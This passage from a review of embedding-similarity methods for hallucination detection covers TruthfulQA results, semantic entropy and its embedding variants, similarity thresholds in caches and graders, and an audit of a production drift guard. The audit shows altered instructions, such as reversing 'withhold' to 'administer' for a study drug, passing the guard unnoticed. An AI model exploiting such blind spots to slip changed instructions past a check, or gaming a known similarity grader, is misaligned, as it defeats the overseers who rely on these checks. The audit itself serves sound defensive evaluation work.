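| Classifier trained on the embeddings | 0.731 |

Cosine similarity and the NLI model both did worse than guessing. In 63.5 percent of comparisons between a truthful answer and a false one, the false answer had the higher cosine similarity to its question, so using cosine similarity as a sign of truth would have favoured the misconceptions.

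The directional index was slightly better than guessing when its average arrow included the truthful answers under test, which a real detector would not have. When Marín repeatedly held back a fifth of the answers for testing, the AUROC dropped to 0.535, with a confidence interval of 0.473 to 0.600, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Marín attributes the inversion to writing style. The truthful answers tend to be longer and more hedged than the false ones, which are short and direct. A confident misconception often repeats the question's terms, while a truthful answer may have to reject the question's premise or add a qualification, and the extra words move its vector away from the question's. The NLI model may have favored the false answers for a similar reason.

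Answer length is an unreliable clue to truthfulness across datasets. False answers are longer than correct ones in HaluEval but shorter in TruthfulQA. A detector that learned from HaluEval to flag long answers as false would tend to flag the truthful ones in TruthfulQA.

The style difference also weakens TruthfulQA as a test of within-frame errors. Marín chose it because the two answers to each question supposedly share their vocabulary, names and sentence structure, but then attributes the results to differences in length and phrasing. If the answers differ in form, the test cannot isolate the effect of truth. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.365 to 0.635, so the answers are partly separable, although the reversed score would presumably be detecting style.

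The classifier's AUROC of 0.731 is open to the same question. It shows that the embeddings contain information that distinguishes truthful from false answers in this collection. Marín concludes that the classifier learned the answers' writing style, which is plausible but untested. Repeating the test on answers rewritten to the same length and degree of certainty would show how much of the signal remains.

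The inversion was much weaker in the 2025 paper, which used 800 TruthfulQA answers. The average angle to the question was 0.782 radians for truthful answers and 0.763 for false ones, a difference of about one degree, and the AUROC was 0.478. Closeness to the question did not indicate truth in either experiment, but how strongly it favoured misconceptions differed between them.

### Errors from counting tokens as independent

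Another experiment shows how easily a study can find a geometric signal that isn't there. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) tried to induce three kinds of failure in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using a group of 15 prompts for each. The first group gave it almost no context, such as "It is". The second could be about either of two subjects, such as "She picked up the bat and". The third combined technical terms that had almost certainly never appeared together in GPT-2's training data. GPT-2 continued each prompt for 60 tokens.

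Korun then measured the cosine similarity between GPT-2's internal vector for each token and the centres of nearby clusters of vectors. When Korun treated all 900 tokens in a group as separate observations, these measurements often differed significantly between groups. But tokens that continue the same prompt share a subject and influence one another, so they aren't independent. If all 60 tokens from a prompt behaved identically, they would amount to one observation, and counting them separately would make the results look almost eight times as precise as they were.

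The angular differences disappeared when Korun averaged the tokens from each prompt and compared the 15 averages per group. Over 20 repetitions of the experiment, one comparison was significant in 80 percent of runs when each token counted as a separate sample, but in only 5 percent when each prompt counted as one sample. Across comparisons, incorrectly counting tokens separately produced significant results 4 to 16 times as often as counting by prompt.

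Some differences in vector length were more consistent. Korun used GPT-2's fixed vector for each word in its vocabulary and found that the unfamiliar technical prompts led to longer vectors than the ambiguous prompts in all 20 runs, significantly so in 18. This is probably because GPT-2's continuations of the technical prompts contained rarer words. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so an embedding-based judge that uses only cosines could not use this signal.

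The experiment used GPT-2's own vectors, not those of a sentence encoder, and nobody checked whether the generated texts were false. It is not direct evidence against Sinha's or Marín's detectors. But the statistical problem can arise in any test that counts parts of a text separately. Marín's results on ExpertQA and WikiBio, for example, use individual claims and sentences. If several of them came from the same answer or biography, the results are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent claims or sentences.

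## Measuring agreement among sampled answers

Sinha's and Marín's detectors compare an answer with its source or its question, whereas methods based on repeated sampling compare a model's answers with one another. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this approach to catch confabulations, which they define as answers that are incorrect and arbitrary. A model that confabulates tends to give a different answer each time, so disagreement among its answers suggests confabulation.

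### From sampled answers to entropy

To compute semantic entropy, a developer samples several answers, often ten or twenty, and a program sorts them into groups with the same meaning. The program then calculates

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model names Paris as the capital of France in six answers and Madrid in four. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67 nats. If all ten answers fall into one group, it is 0. If every answer forms its own group, it reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30.

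Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. If the six "Paris" answers account for 80 percent of the total probability, the entropy falls to 0.50. Some commercial providers don't release these probabilities, so outside developers often have to count answers instead.

The standard method groups answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other, given the question. The method checks both directions because "in Paris" entails "in France" but not the reverse.

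Mistakes in grouping can lower or raise the score. If the program merges the "Paris" and "Madrid" answers, the entropy drops from 0.67 to 0 and the model looks certain. If all ten answers name Paris, five as a single word and five in a full sentence, but the program separates the two forms, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, slightly higher than for the real disagreement.

Taking too few samples also lowers the score. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual calculation underestimates entropy at typical sample sizes, because some of the meanings a model could produce never appear. In a simple statistical model where a few meanings are common and the rest are rare, ten samples should miss at least one meaning if there are more than four in total.

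NLI models also make mistakes when grouping answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pairs of answers merged by a small NLI model, in which 8 percent of the merges were clearly wrong. On two sets of short factual questions, using this model instead of simple text matching lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points. An embedding model therefore doesn't have to be very accurate to compete with NLI.

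### Grouping answers by their embeddings

The simplest embedding version puts two answers in the same group if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) did this in five languages with LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, and set the threshold at 0.75 after native speakers had evaluated the results. Classifiers that used the judged model's internal states detected hallucinations better than this method in every language, but they were trained on labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the grouping contributed to the weaker results.

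*HEDGE* (2025), a detector for answers to questions about images, tunes its similarity threshold to maximise AUROC. Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, cluster answers with K-medoids, which picks K of the answers as representatives and assigns each of the others to the nearest one. They try different values of K, looking for groups that are compact and well separated. They report that this clustering can replace NLI with "limited degradation".

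Raveendran and colleagues also tuned two settings for the best AUROC on each combination of model and dataset. This tuning requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, which a developer may not have for a new type of question. Their method also forms at least two groups unless all the vectors are practically identical, so ten differently worded "Paris" answers would have an entropy above 0 even though they agree.

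Using the same encoder to group sampled answers and to grade them can hide the encoder's mistakes. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), one encoder helps group the answers and also labels an answer correct if its cosine similarity to a reference answer is high enough. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris" and the encoder can't distinguish it from "Madrid". It will merge the two answers, which makes the model look certain, and then mark "Madrid" as correct, so the evaluation counts the detector's missed error as a success.

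Some methods skip the grouping step. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) proposes averaging the cosine similarity of all pairs of answers. The paper argues that entailment is too strict, citing two answers that an NLI model separated because their phrasing referred to time differently, although their cosine similarity was 0.893. But a high similarity is weak evidence that two answers agree, since a claim and an edited version that reverses it can score even higher.

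### Comparison operators and aggregators

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) divides each of these methods into a comparison operator, which scores each pair of answers, and an aggregator, which combines the scores. Semantic entropy uses an NLI model as its operator and the entropy of the groups as its aggregator. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have worked mainly on aggregators while borrowing operators built for other tasks.

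Hoche and colleagues tested the borrowed operators on answers to questions people had typed into a search engine. For the first test, a language model changed the key fact in 1,000 correct answers and kept the rest of the wording, for example by crediting *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin. The other tests compared answers with different facts but the same last four words, the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest, and a full correct sentence with just the name it should contain. The last column gives the scores of an operator they trained themselves.

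| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Mean similarity, borrowed operator | Trained operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key fact replaced | no | 0.91 (sentence encoder) | 0.45 |
| Same last four words | no | 0.87 (language model's internal states) | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answer | yes | 0.29 (NLI model) | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | yes | 0.36 (sentence encoder), 0.27 (NLI model) | 0.57 |

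The sentence encoder gave pairs of contradictory answers an average cosine similarity of 0.91. It gave equivalent pairs, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", an average of 0.36, which one would expect for unrelated texts. No single threshold could merge most of the equivalent pairs and keep most of the contradictory pairs apart.

The first test has no control, such as a harmless edit of the same size, so the 0.91 doesn't show how much the changed fact lowered the cosine. The low NLI scores are partly correct as judgments of entailment. A long answer may add that Darwin published the book in 1859, which "Charles Darwin" does not entail. For semantic entropy this is still a mistake, because both give the same answer to the question. The trained operator also had an advantage because its training questions, though different from the test questions, came from the same collection,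 and the same language model answered them.

### Why ordinary embeddings beat semantic entropy

Hoche and colleagues then tested complete methods on three language models and three models that also accept images. Each model answered questions from three datasets, giving 18 combinations of model and dataset. For each question, they sampled 20 answers and recorded one more answer, which another language model marked right or wrong. In the AUROCs below, the positive cases are the questions where the marked answer was wrong.

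| Method | Borrowed operator | Mean AUROC | With trained operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | NLI model, yes or no | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy, better version | NLI model, probabilities | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Eigenvalue score | sentence encoder | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The encoder that gave contradictory answers a cosine of 0.91 still beat NLI-based semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.679 against 0.610. It had the higher average on all six datasets. AUROC depends only on how a method ranks questions, so an encoder can do well even if all its cosines are high, as long as they are slightly lower when a model's answers disagree.

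The eigenvalue score starts with a table of the cosines between the vectors of every pair of answers. The table's eigenvalues measure how far the vectors extend along perpendicular directions, and for N answers they add up to N. Dividing each eigenvalue by N gives a share λ, and the score is −Σ λ log λ. If all the vectors point the same way, one share is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 0.

The next table applies this to ten answers with invented cosines.

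| Ten answers | Cosines | Eigenvalue score |
|---|---|---|
| All "Paris", identical wording | 1 | 0 |
| Six "Paris", four "Madrid", identical wording within each group | 0.91 between groups | 0.18 |
| All "Paris", each worded differently | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Six "Paris", four "Madrid", each worded differently | 0.95 within groups, 0.86 between | 0.44 |

A threshold of 0.80 would merge all the answers in every row and give an entropy of 0 each time. The eigenvalue score keeps the small differences. When wording is equally varied, disagreement raises the score from 0 to 0.18 in one comparison and from 0.28 to 0.44 in the other.

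The ranking can be wrong when answers to some questions vary more in wording than answers to others. Ten differently worded answers that all give "Paris" score 0.28, while answers that disagree but share the same phrasing score 0.18. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out more generally that distances between answers reflect differences in wording as well as meaning. It recommends grouping equivalent answers first and then measuring the distances between groups, which again requires an operator that can recognise which answers are equivalent.

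Hoche and colleagues do not show how much of the encoder's 0.679 came from disagreement about facts. A model may also vary its wording more when it doesn't know the answer, and an embedding score would reflect that. Their first diagnostic test was also unusually hard because it changed only the key fact, while sampled answers that disagree can differ in many other words.

The result is also weaker evidence for embeddings over NLI than it seems. Kernel language entropy used the same NLI model but kept its probabilities instead of reducing them to yes or no, and its AUROC was 0.682, about the same as the embeddings'. Much of semantic entropy's weakness in this experiment therefore came from how it used the NLI model. This counts against Hoche and colleagues' claim that the operator, rather than the aggregator, is the limiting factor, because using the NLI output differently raised AUROC by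 0.07, nearly as much as the trained operator added to the eigenvalue score.

### Training an operator to compare facts

Hoche and colleagues built their operator by training the same sentence encoder further. They took 3,160 questions, sampled ten answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B and had another language model mark each answer against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. From each of these they drew two correct answers, a and b, and an incorrect answer c. The encoder takes the question together with each answer, and training reduces the loss

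max(0, cos(a, c) − cos(a, b) + 0.2)

The loss is 0 when cos(a, b), the similarity between the two correct answers, is at least 0.2 higher than cos(a, c), the similarity between a and the incorrect answer. If cos(a, b) is 0.90 and cos(a, c) is 0.85, the loss is 0.15, so training pushes the incorrect answer away from a. All three answers are about the same topic, so the encoder can't reduce the loss much by responding to topic alone.

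Most of the improvement came from using incorrect answers to the same question as negatives. The untrained encoder had an AUROC of 0.679 with the eigenvalue score. Training that only pulled correct answers together lowered this to 0.650. Adding answers to other questions as negatives raised it to 0.705, and using incorrect answers to the same question raised it to 0.759. Removing the question from the input had a much smaller effect, lowering the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742.

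The trained operator improved 120 of 126 results from seven methods, each run on 18 combinations of model and dataset. These models and datasets had not appeared in the operator's training data, so the improvement carried over to new material. However, the 126 results are not independent, because the seven methods ran on the same questions. One of the seven uses the operator only to weight the tokens of a single answer, not to compare answers.

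The operator is also faster than the NLI model. It compared the 20 answers to a question in 0.03 to 0.04 seconds, while the NLI model took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. These times exclude generating the 20 answers, which takes equally long for both methods.

Methods that group answers still need a threshold. Hoche and colleagues fixed theirs at 0.5 in advance. For the version of semantic entropy that counts answers, the AUROC was 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.751 at 0.7, but they kept 0.5 because choosing the best value on the test data would have made the comparison unfair.

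### Replacing NLI with an untrained encoder

Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, replaced NLI with an ordinary embedding model and did no further training. Their method, EGKE, is a version of kernel language entropy. It treats the sampled answers as points in a network and links every pair with a weight

w = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where x and y are the answers' vectors and σ is a width that the researchers choose. For vectors of length 1, this simplifies to exp(−(1 − cos)/σ²). A small width gives a high weight only to answers that are almost identical.

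| Cosine between two answers | Weight, width 0.1 | Weight, width 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.90 |
| 0.91 | 0.0001 | 0.83 |

Hoche and colleagues, using a different encoder, found that contradictory answers had an average cosine of 0.91. Such answers would be closely linked in the network at a width of 0.7 and effectively unconnected at 0.1. But the link to a paraphrase with a cosine of 0.95 would also lose nearly all its weight at 0.1, so the narrow width makes the standard for agreement much stricter without making the encoder better at identifying which answers agree.

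EGKE then models how heat would spread through the network, using the heat kernel K = exp(−t(D − W)) with t = 0.3. Here W is the matrix of weights, and D is a diagonal matrix containing each answer's total weight. EGKE rescales K and computes an entropy from its eigenvalues, as in the eigenvalue score. The entropy is low when the answers are strongly linked and high when they are isolated.

The effect of the width is clearer in the full score. Ten identical answers score 1.30 at either width. Six identical "Paris" answers and four identical "Madrid" answers, with a cosine of 0.91 between the groups, score 2.01 at a width of 0.1 but only 1.47 at 0.7. The narrow width separates agreement from disagreement much more clearly, but only if answers that agree also have the same wording. Ten differently worded "Paris" answers with cosines of 0.95 to one another would score 2.30 at the narrow width,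 which is the maximum for ten answers, so real disagreement could hardly raise the score further.

This weakness matters less for short answers. EGKE converts answers to lowercase and removes punctuation before embedding them, so "Paris." and "paris" become identical. It also places the question before each answer, which gives a bare name or number some context.

Sankalpana and colleagues tested six language models on five datasets, with 400 questions from each dataset and ten answers per question. EGKE had the highest mean AUROC of the methods they compared, at 0.793 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging their published results gives 0.792 for NLI-based semantic entropy and 0.766 for kernel language entropy with NLI. EGKE was practically tied with semantic entropy and clearly ahead of kernel language entropy, the method it modifies.

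The tie depended on the width. EGKE's mean AUROC was about 0.79 at a width of 0.1, 0.77 at 0.2 and 0.75 at 0.7. The researchers chose 0.1 after trying seven widths on the same models and datasets used for the final results, though 0.1 was best for all six models. It was also the narrowest width they tried, so a smaller one might do better.

Questions with numerical answers were an exception. On SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic problems, EGKE beat neither semantic entropy nor kernel language entropy with NLI on any of the six models. It averaged 0.80 there, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. On the other four datasets, it averaged 0.79, against 0.78. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04 in the individual results, but EGKE's lower average on SVAMP fits the evidence that embeddings represent numbers poorly.

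### Why the two experiments differ

Hoche and colleagues found a clear advantage for embeddings over semantic entropy, while Sankalpana and colleagues found almost none. The experiments differ in many ways.

| | Hoche and colleagues | Sankalpana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | sentence-t5-large, without the question | bge-large-en-v1.5, with the question |
| Judged models | Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and three models that accept images | two versions each of Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B |
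| Datasets | TriviaQA, HotpotQA, WebQuestions and three sets of questions about images | TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions, SVAMP and BioASQ |
| Answers per question | 20 | 10 |
| Mean AUROC, untrained embeddings | 0.679 | 0.793 |
| Mean AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.792 |

TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, is the only dataset used in both papers. Embedding methods scored about the same in each, 0.76 to 0.81 for Hoche and colleagues and 0.78 to 0.81 for Sankalpana and colleagues. Semantic entropy scored 0.77 to 0.80 in the EGKE experiment but only 0.46 to 0.67 in the other. The papers' results therefore differ mostly in how well the NLI method worked.

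Answer length may explain this. Hoche and colleagues deliberately put no limit on the length or form of the answers, and their NLI model often failed to match a short correct answer with a long one. If the NLI model puts answers that agree into separate groups, semantic entropy rises on questions that the answering model reliably answers correctly. Neither paper tests this explanation by running both methods on the same questions with short and long answers.

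The high scores in the EGKE experiment may also depend on the judged models, which date from 2023. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on the same five datasets, among others. Its results on those five average an AUROC of about 0.65 for Llama-3-8B and 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.79 for the older models. The two studies labelled answers differently, so the age of the models is only one possible cause of the gap. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and none of the three papers shows how agreement-based methods perform on those.

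Villani and colleagues also tested a score based on the token probabilities of a single answer. On GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 0.68 over their eight datasets, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for kernel language entropy. A developer with access to token probabilities may therefore gain little from sampling and comparing answers, whichever comparison operator they use.

### Errors that a model repeats

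If a model answers "Madrid" all ten times, its answers have an entropy of 0, however good the comparison operator is. The operator that Hoche and colleagues trained gave two wordings of the false claim about Madrid a similarity of 0.98, almost the same as for two wordings of the true claim about Paris. They consider this the right result because an operator should measure whether two answers agree, not whether they are true.

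Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer across samples, and found AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 across four language models and two datasets. Selecting errors for this consistency guarantees that they have the lowest possible entropy, so correct answers can hardly score lower.

Common misconceptions produce a similar problem without any such selection. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA. Average entropy was higher for incorrect answers (0.115) than for correct ones (0.060), but both values were close to 0. The test used five samples per question, so it may have missed some disagreement. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same task, which suggests that those states contained information about correctness that the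 repeated answers did not reveal.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of the model Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, using five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. Althoubi could restrict nine of the comparisons to questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, and the pattern held in all nine.

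Althoubi compared final answers by exact match, as numbers or option letters, so a poor comparison method can't explain this result. Reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half of a model's eight answers were correct fell from 37 to 14 percent, but disagreement among the answers was a weaker sign of the errors that remained.

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current uncertainty methods share this limit. A better encoder can reduce grouping mistakes, but it can't supply outside evidence about which group is right.

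Answers from a different model can supply some of that evidence. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* likewise reports that when a model's own answers agree, other models disagree with it more often if the answer is wrong. Comparing models still fails when both have learned the same misconception, because their answers will agree.

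## Similarity thresholds in deployed systems

A similarity gate compares a cosine similarity with a fixed threshold and acts on the result, whereas semantic entropy gives a developer a score to interpret. Frias searched software by keyword for such gates and found 36 candidates. Of the 11 that Frias examined, nine were real gates, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. Frias did not sample systematically, so these counts don't show how common the gates are.

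The table gives four of the thresholds, converted to cosines. LlamaIndex and LangChain are widely used frameworks for building applications on language models. Frias read their thresholds from the installed packages.

| Gate | Decision | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex answer grader | Does the answer match the reference? | 0.80 |
| LangChain redundancy filter | Does this document repeat another? | 0.95 |
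| Semantic cache | Can a stored answer serve a new question? | 0.80 |
| Audited drift guard | Does a rewritten instruction keep its meaning? | 0.60 |

One vendor's filter blocks requests that resemble listed examples but has no default similarity threshold. According to its documentation, *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, developers set the threshold themselves because scores from different embedding models are not comparable.

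### An audit of a drift guard

Frias audited a drift guard used in production but did not name the system. The guard computes drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity of two texts and fires when drift exceeds 0.4, that is, when the similarity is below 0.60.

Frias tested the guard on two sets of texts, with 56 altered instructions and 15 faithful rewrites in total. The second set was written in a separate session without access to the first set or the code. The guard approved all 71 texts, so it caught none of the altered instructions and raised no false alarms.

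The altered instructions had cosine similarities to the originals between 0.832 and 0.9997, far above the 0.60 at which the guard would have fired. One original began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a cosine of 0.9608, a drift of about 0.04, which is one tenth of the drift needed to trigger the guard.

A higher threshold would not have solved the problem. The faithful rewrites had cosines between 0.869 and 0.993, and any threshold high enough to reject the study-drug reversal would also have rejected at least one of them. Even when Frias picked the best threshold using the test data itself, balanced accuracy was only 0.573 on the first set and 0.550 on the second, compared with 0.5 for approving everything.

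The guard's drift score was much worse at detecting some kinds of change than others. The next table gives its AUROC for telling altered instructions from faithful rewrites.

| Change | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation, such as "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

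In the first set, every weakened obligation had a higher cosine similarity to its original than any faithful rewrite did. Cosine similarity detected negation, the best-known blind spot, about as well as chance. Each figure is based on a handful of altered instructions and five or ten faithful rewrites, so the exact values are uncertain, but in both sets cosine similarity detected changes to obligations and quantities much less well than negation.

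One audit by one author can establish that a deployed guard's threshold was far from the scores of the errors it should catch. The gap between 0.832 and the threshold of 0.60 is too wide for sampling error to explain, and Frias released the test material so that others can repeat the measurement. The audit can't show how often such rewrites occurred in use, or whether they caused harm, because Frias wrote the test instructions rather than taking them from the system's logs. Frias also reports no test of rewrites that change the subject entirely. Those might score below 0.60, so the guard may still catch some failures.

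### Answer graders and redundancy filters

Frias also ran framework components at their default settings on the same project's test texts. Across the nine encoder configurations, the answer grader accepted between 42.5 and 85 percent of wrong answers. Its acceptance rate for right answers was only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points higher. When two documents disagreed, the redundancy filter dropped one of them 20 to 90 percent of the time. This can hide the conflict from the language model, which then receives only one side of it.

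Frias applied five shipped thresholds to the texts of the two-by-two experiment, giving 90 combinations of threshold, configuration and task. The results were similar across thresholds, with balanced accuracy ranging from 0.450 to 0.700 and a median of 0.525. Frias tested the components on one author's texts, with encoders that a given application might not use, so the results don't measure error rates in working products.

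None of the four component test suites that Frias read included a pair of texts with shared wording and opposite decisions. Frias thinks this gap is why such gates reach users. That may be part of the explanation, but at least one vendor knows about the problem. LlamaIndex's documentation page *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* compares "The sky is yellow" with the reference "The sky is blue". The pair scores 0.918, which passes the example's threshold of 0.6 and would also pass the default of 0.8. The page then warns that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because embedding similarity mainly captures relevance.

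Other vendors offer comparable checks with different limits. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a grader that uses cosine similarity, with a pass mark set by the developer. OpenAI allows developers to use it to evaluate models but not to fine-tune them, and is phasing out all its graders. If a model is optimised to raise a fixed, known similarity score, a high score may no longer indicate a good answer. Google Cloud's "semantic similarity" check uses grades from 0 to 4 and, unlike cosine similarity, reserves its lowest grade for complete inconsistency or contradiction.

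### Wrong answers from semantic caches

A semantic cache stores earlier questions with their answers. When a new question arrives, the cache finds the stored question with the nearest embedding and, if their cosine similarity is above a threshold, returns the stored answer without calling the language model. This saves money and time, but "How do I pause my subscription?" can retrieve the answer to "How do I cancel my subscription?"

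Vendors publish thresholds for caches too. An example in the user guide from Redis, a database company, uses a cosine distance of 0.1, or a cosine similarity of 0.90. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a similarity threshold of 0.95 as strict, with very low risk to quality, and recommends it for medical, legal and financial applications. The study-drug reversal scored above 0.95, though with one particular encoder and in a different kind of gate.

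A case study on the software news site InfoQ tested seven embedding models for a bank's question-answering service. Each test started with an empty cache and a similarity threshold of 0.7, and used 1,000 queries (ten phrasings of each of 100 banking questions). The cache returned wrong answers to between 19.3 and 99 percent of all queries, depending on the model.

The published percentages show how two models reached 99 percent. Each cache called the language model only once, for the first query, then gave that stored answer to the other 999. Only nine of those were rewordings of the first question, so 990 answers were wrong. One of the two was an E5 model, and Cao found that E5 models give even nearly unrelated sentences cosine similarities of at least 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 therefore filters out very little with such a model.

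Tuning the threshold for each model cut wrong answers to between 13.4 and 27.2 percent of queries. Loading the cache in advance with all 100 standard questions and 300 similar but different ones cut them to between 5.8 and 18.3 percent, and keeping vague and misspelt queries out of the cache cut them further, to between 3.8 and 9.2 percent. The bank's engineers conclude that the contents of the cache matter more than the choice of model or threshold. The design of their test favours that conclusion, because the loaded cache always held the right question. Customers also ask questions that no stored entry answers, and in Deng's lookup test, an embedding search for such a question almost always returned a similar but wrong entry if one existed.

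*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) measured wrong answers on a much larger scale, using 60,000 chatbot requests and 150,000 search queries. The percentages in the table are shares of all requests.

| Threshold | Chat, answered from cache | Chat, wrong answer | Search, answered from cache | Search, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
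| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Xin and Abouelseoud checked the labels and found that these error rates are overstated. The benchmarks count a reused answer as wrong if the two questions belong to different groups, even when one answer would serve both. For example, "Citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card" were in different groups. An annotator who could not see the labels judged a sample of matches with cosines of at least 0.97. From this sample, the researchers estimate that the reused answer was acceptable in 82 percent of the chat matches and 88 percent of the search matches that the benchmarks counted as wrong.

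Correcting the table with those estimates lowers the estimated share of requests that get wrong answers at a threshold of 0.97 to less than 1 percent in both collections. At 0.80 the correction is smaller, because labels for less similar pairs erred in both directions, and the corrected shares are about 7 percent for chat and 22 percent for search. These figures are rough, since one person did all the checking and saw only 50 of the less similar pairs from each collection.

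The corrected figures support strict gates for some uses. Almost identical search queries usually had the same intent, whereas the near-identical instructions in Frias's audit did not. Frias's instructions came from a test of altered meanings, while the search queries came from ordinary logs, so a gate's error rate depends heavily on which kind of pair it receives. A strict gate is also less useful, since at a threshold of 0.97 it answered only 28 percent of the search queries. *SemReuse* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for repeated questions about database records. A threshold of 0.8 lowered precision to 0.900, while 0.9 restored accuracy but saved little more than reusing answers to identical requests.

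Xin and Abouelseoud found that cosine similarity did better than an ordinary cross-encoder at picking out correct cached answers among search matches with cosines between 0.80 and 0.97. Among the 5 percent of these matches with the highest cosines, the cached answer was right 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for the 5 percent the cross-encoder scored highest. The cross-encoder had been trained on web search, where a relevant passage counts as a success.

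Caches do worse when the meaning of a question depends on context outside the question. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) tested follow-up questions, where "What about the cheaper one?" can mean different things in different conversations. Embedding distance distinguished acceptable from unacceptable reuse of a cached answer with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74. A language model decided what was acceptable, so the figures measure agreement with that model.

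Prompts built from a template are another hard case. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache, a widely used cache, on 10,000 synthetic prompts with similar structures but different details, such as the item to buy. Every answer it reused was wrong. No two prompts were identical, so a cache that returns whole answers had little chance of being right. GPTCache should have returned no cached answers, but it returned some because the cosine similarity between prompts was too high to rule them out.

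In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers choose models for caches by the wrong measure. The usual measure is how well a model ranks good matches above bad ones, but a cache needs scores that work with one fixed threshold. They found that the drop in performance between the two depended on how a model was trained, not on how much training data it had.

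### Answer scores and human ratings

Another way to evaluate an embedding-based score is to compare it with people's ratings of the same answers. Ragas, a library for evaluating systems that answer from documents, has an embedding-based score called "answer relevance". *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) defines this score as the average cosine similarity between the user's question and a set of questions that a language model writes to fit the answer.

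*RAGXplain* (2025) cites a 2024 test in which Ragas's answer relevance score had an agreement of 0.78 with human annotators. Ragas's faithfulness score, which uses a language model to check claims against the source, reached 0.95. The 0.78 is respectable, but it measures agreement about relevance, not truth. The relevance score measures how similar the user's question is to a question that a language model writes from the answer. If a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and gets the false answer "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the language model would probably write the user's exact question, giving the false answer a top score.

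Comparisons with a reference answer come closer to measuring truth. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) ranked answers with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, and with two measures of word overlap. All three rankings correlated poorly with human judgments. This is only indirect evidence about the cosine graders in LlamaIndex and OpenAI's software, because BERTScore doesn't reduce each answer to a single vector as they do.

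Even a high correlation with human ratings would not show that a score can tell correct answers from false ones. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared scores from four evaluation libraries with two people's ratings of one system's answers to 96 business questions. Brabant points out that a score measuring only the difficulty of each question would correlate with the ratings, because easy questions tend to get better answers. Yet such a score would give every system the same marks. Ruling this out requires comparing several answers to the same question, such as a correct one and a false one.

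### Embedding measures of agent drift

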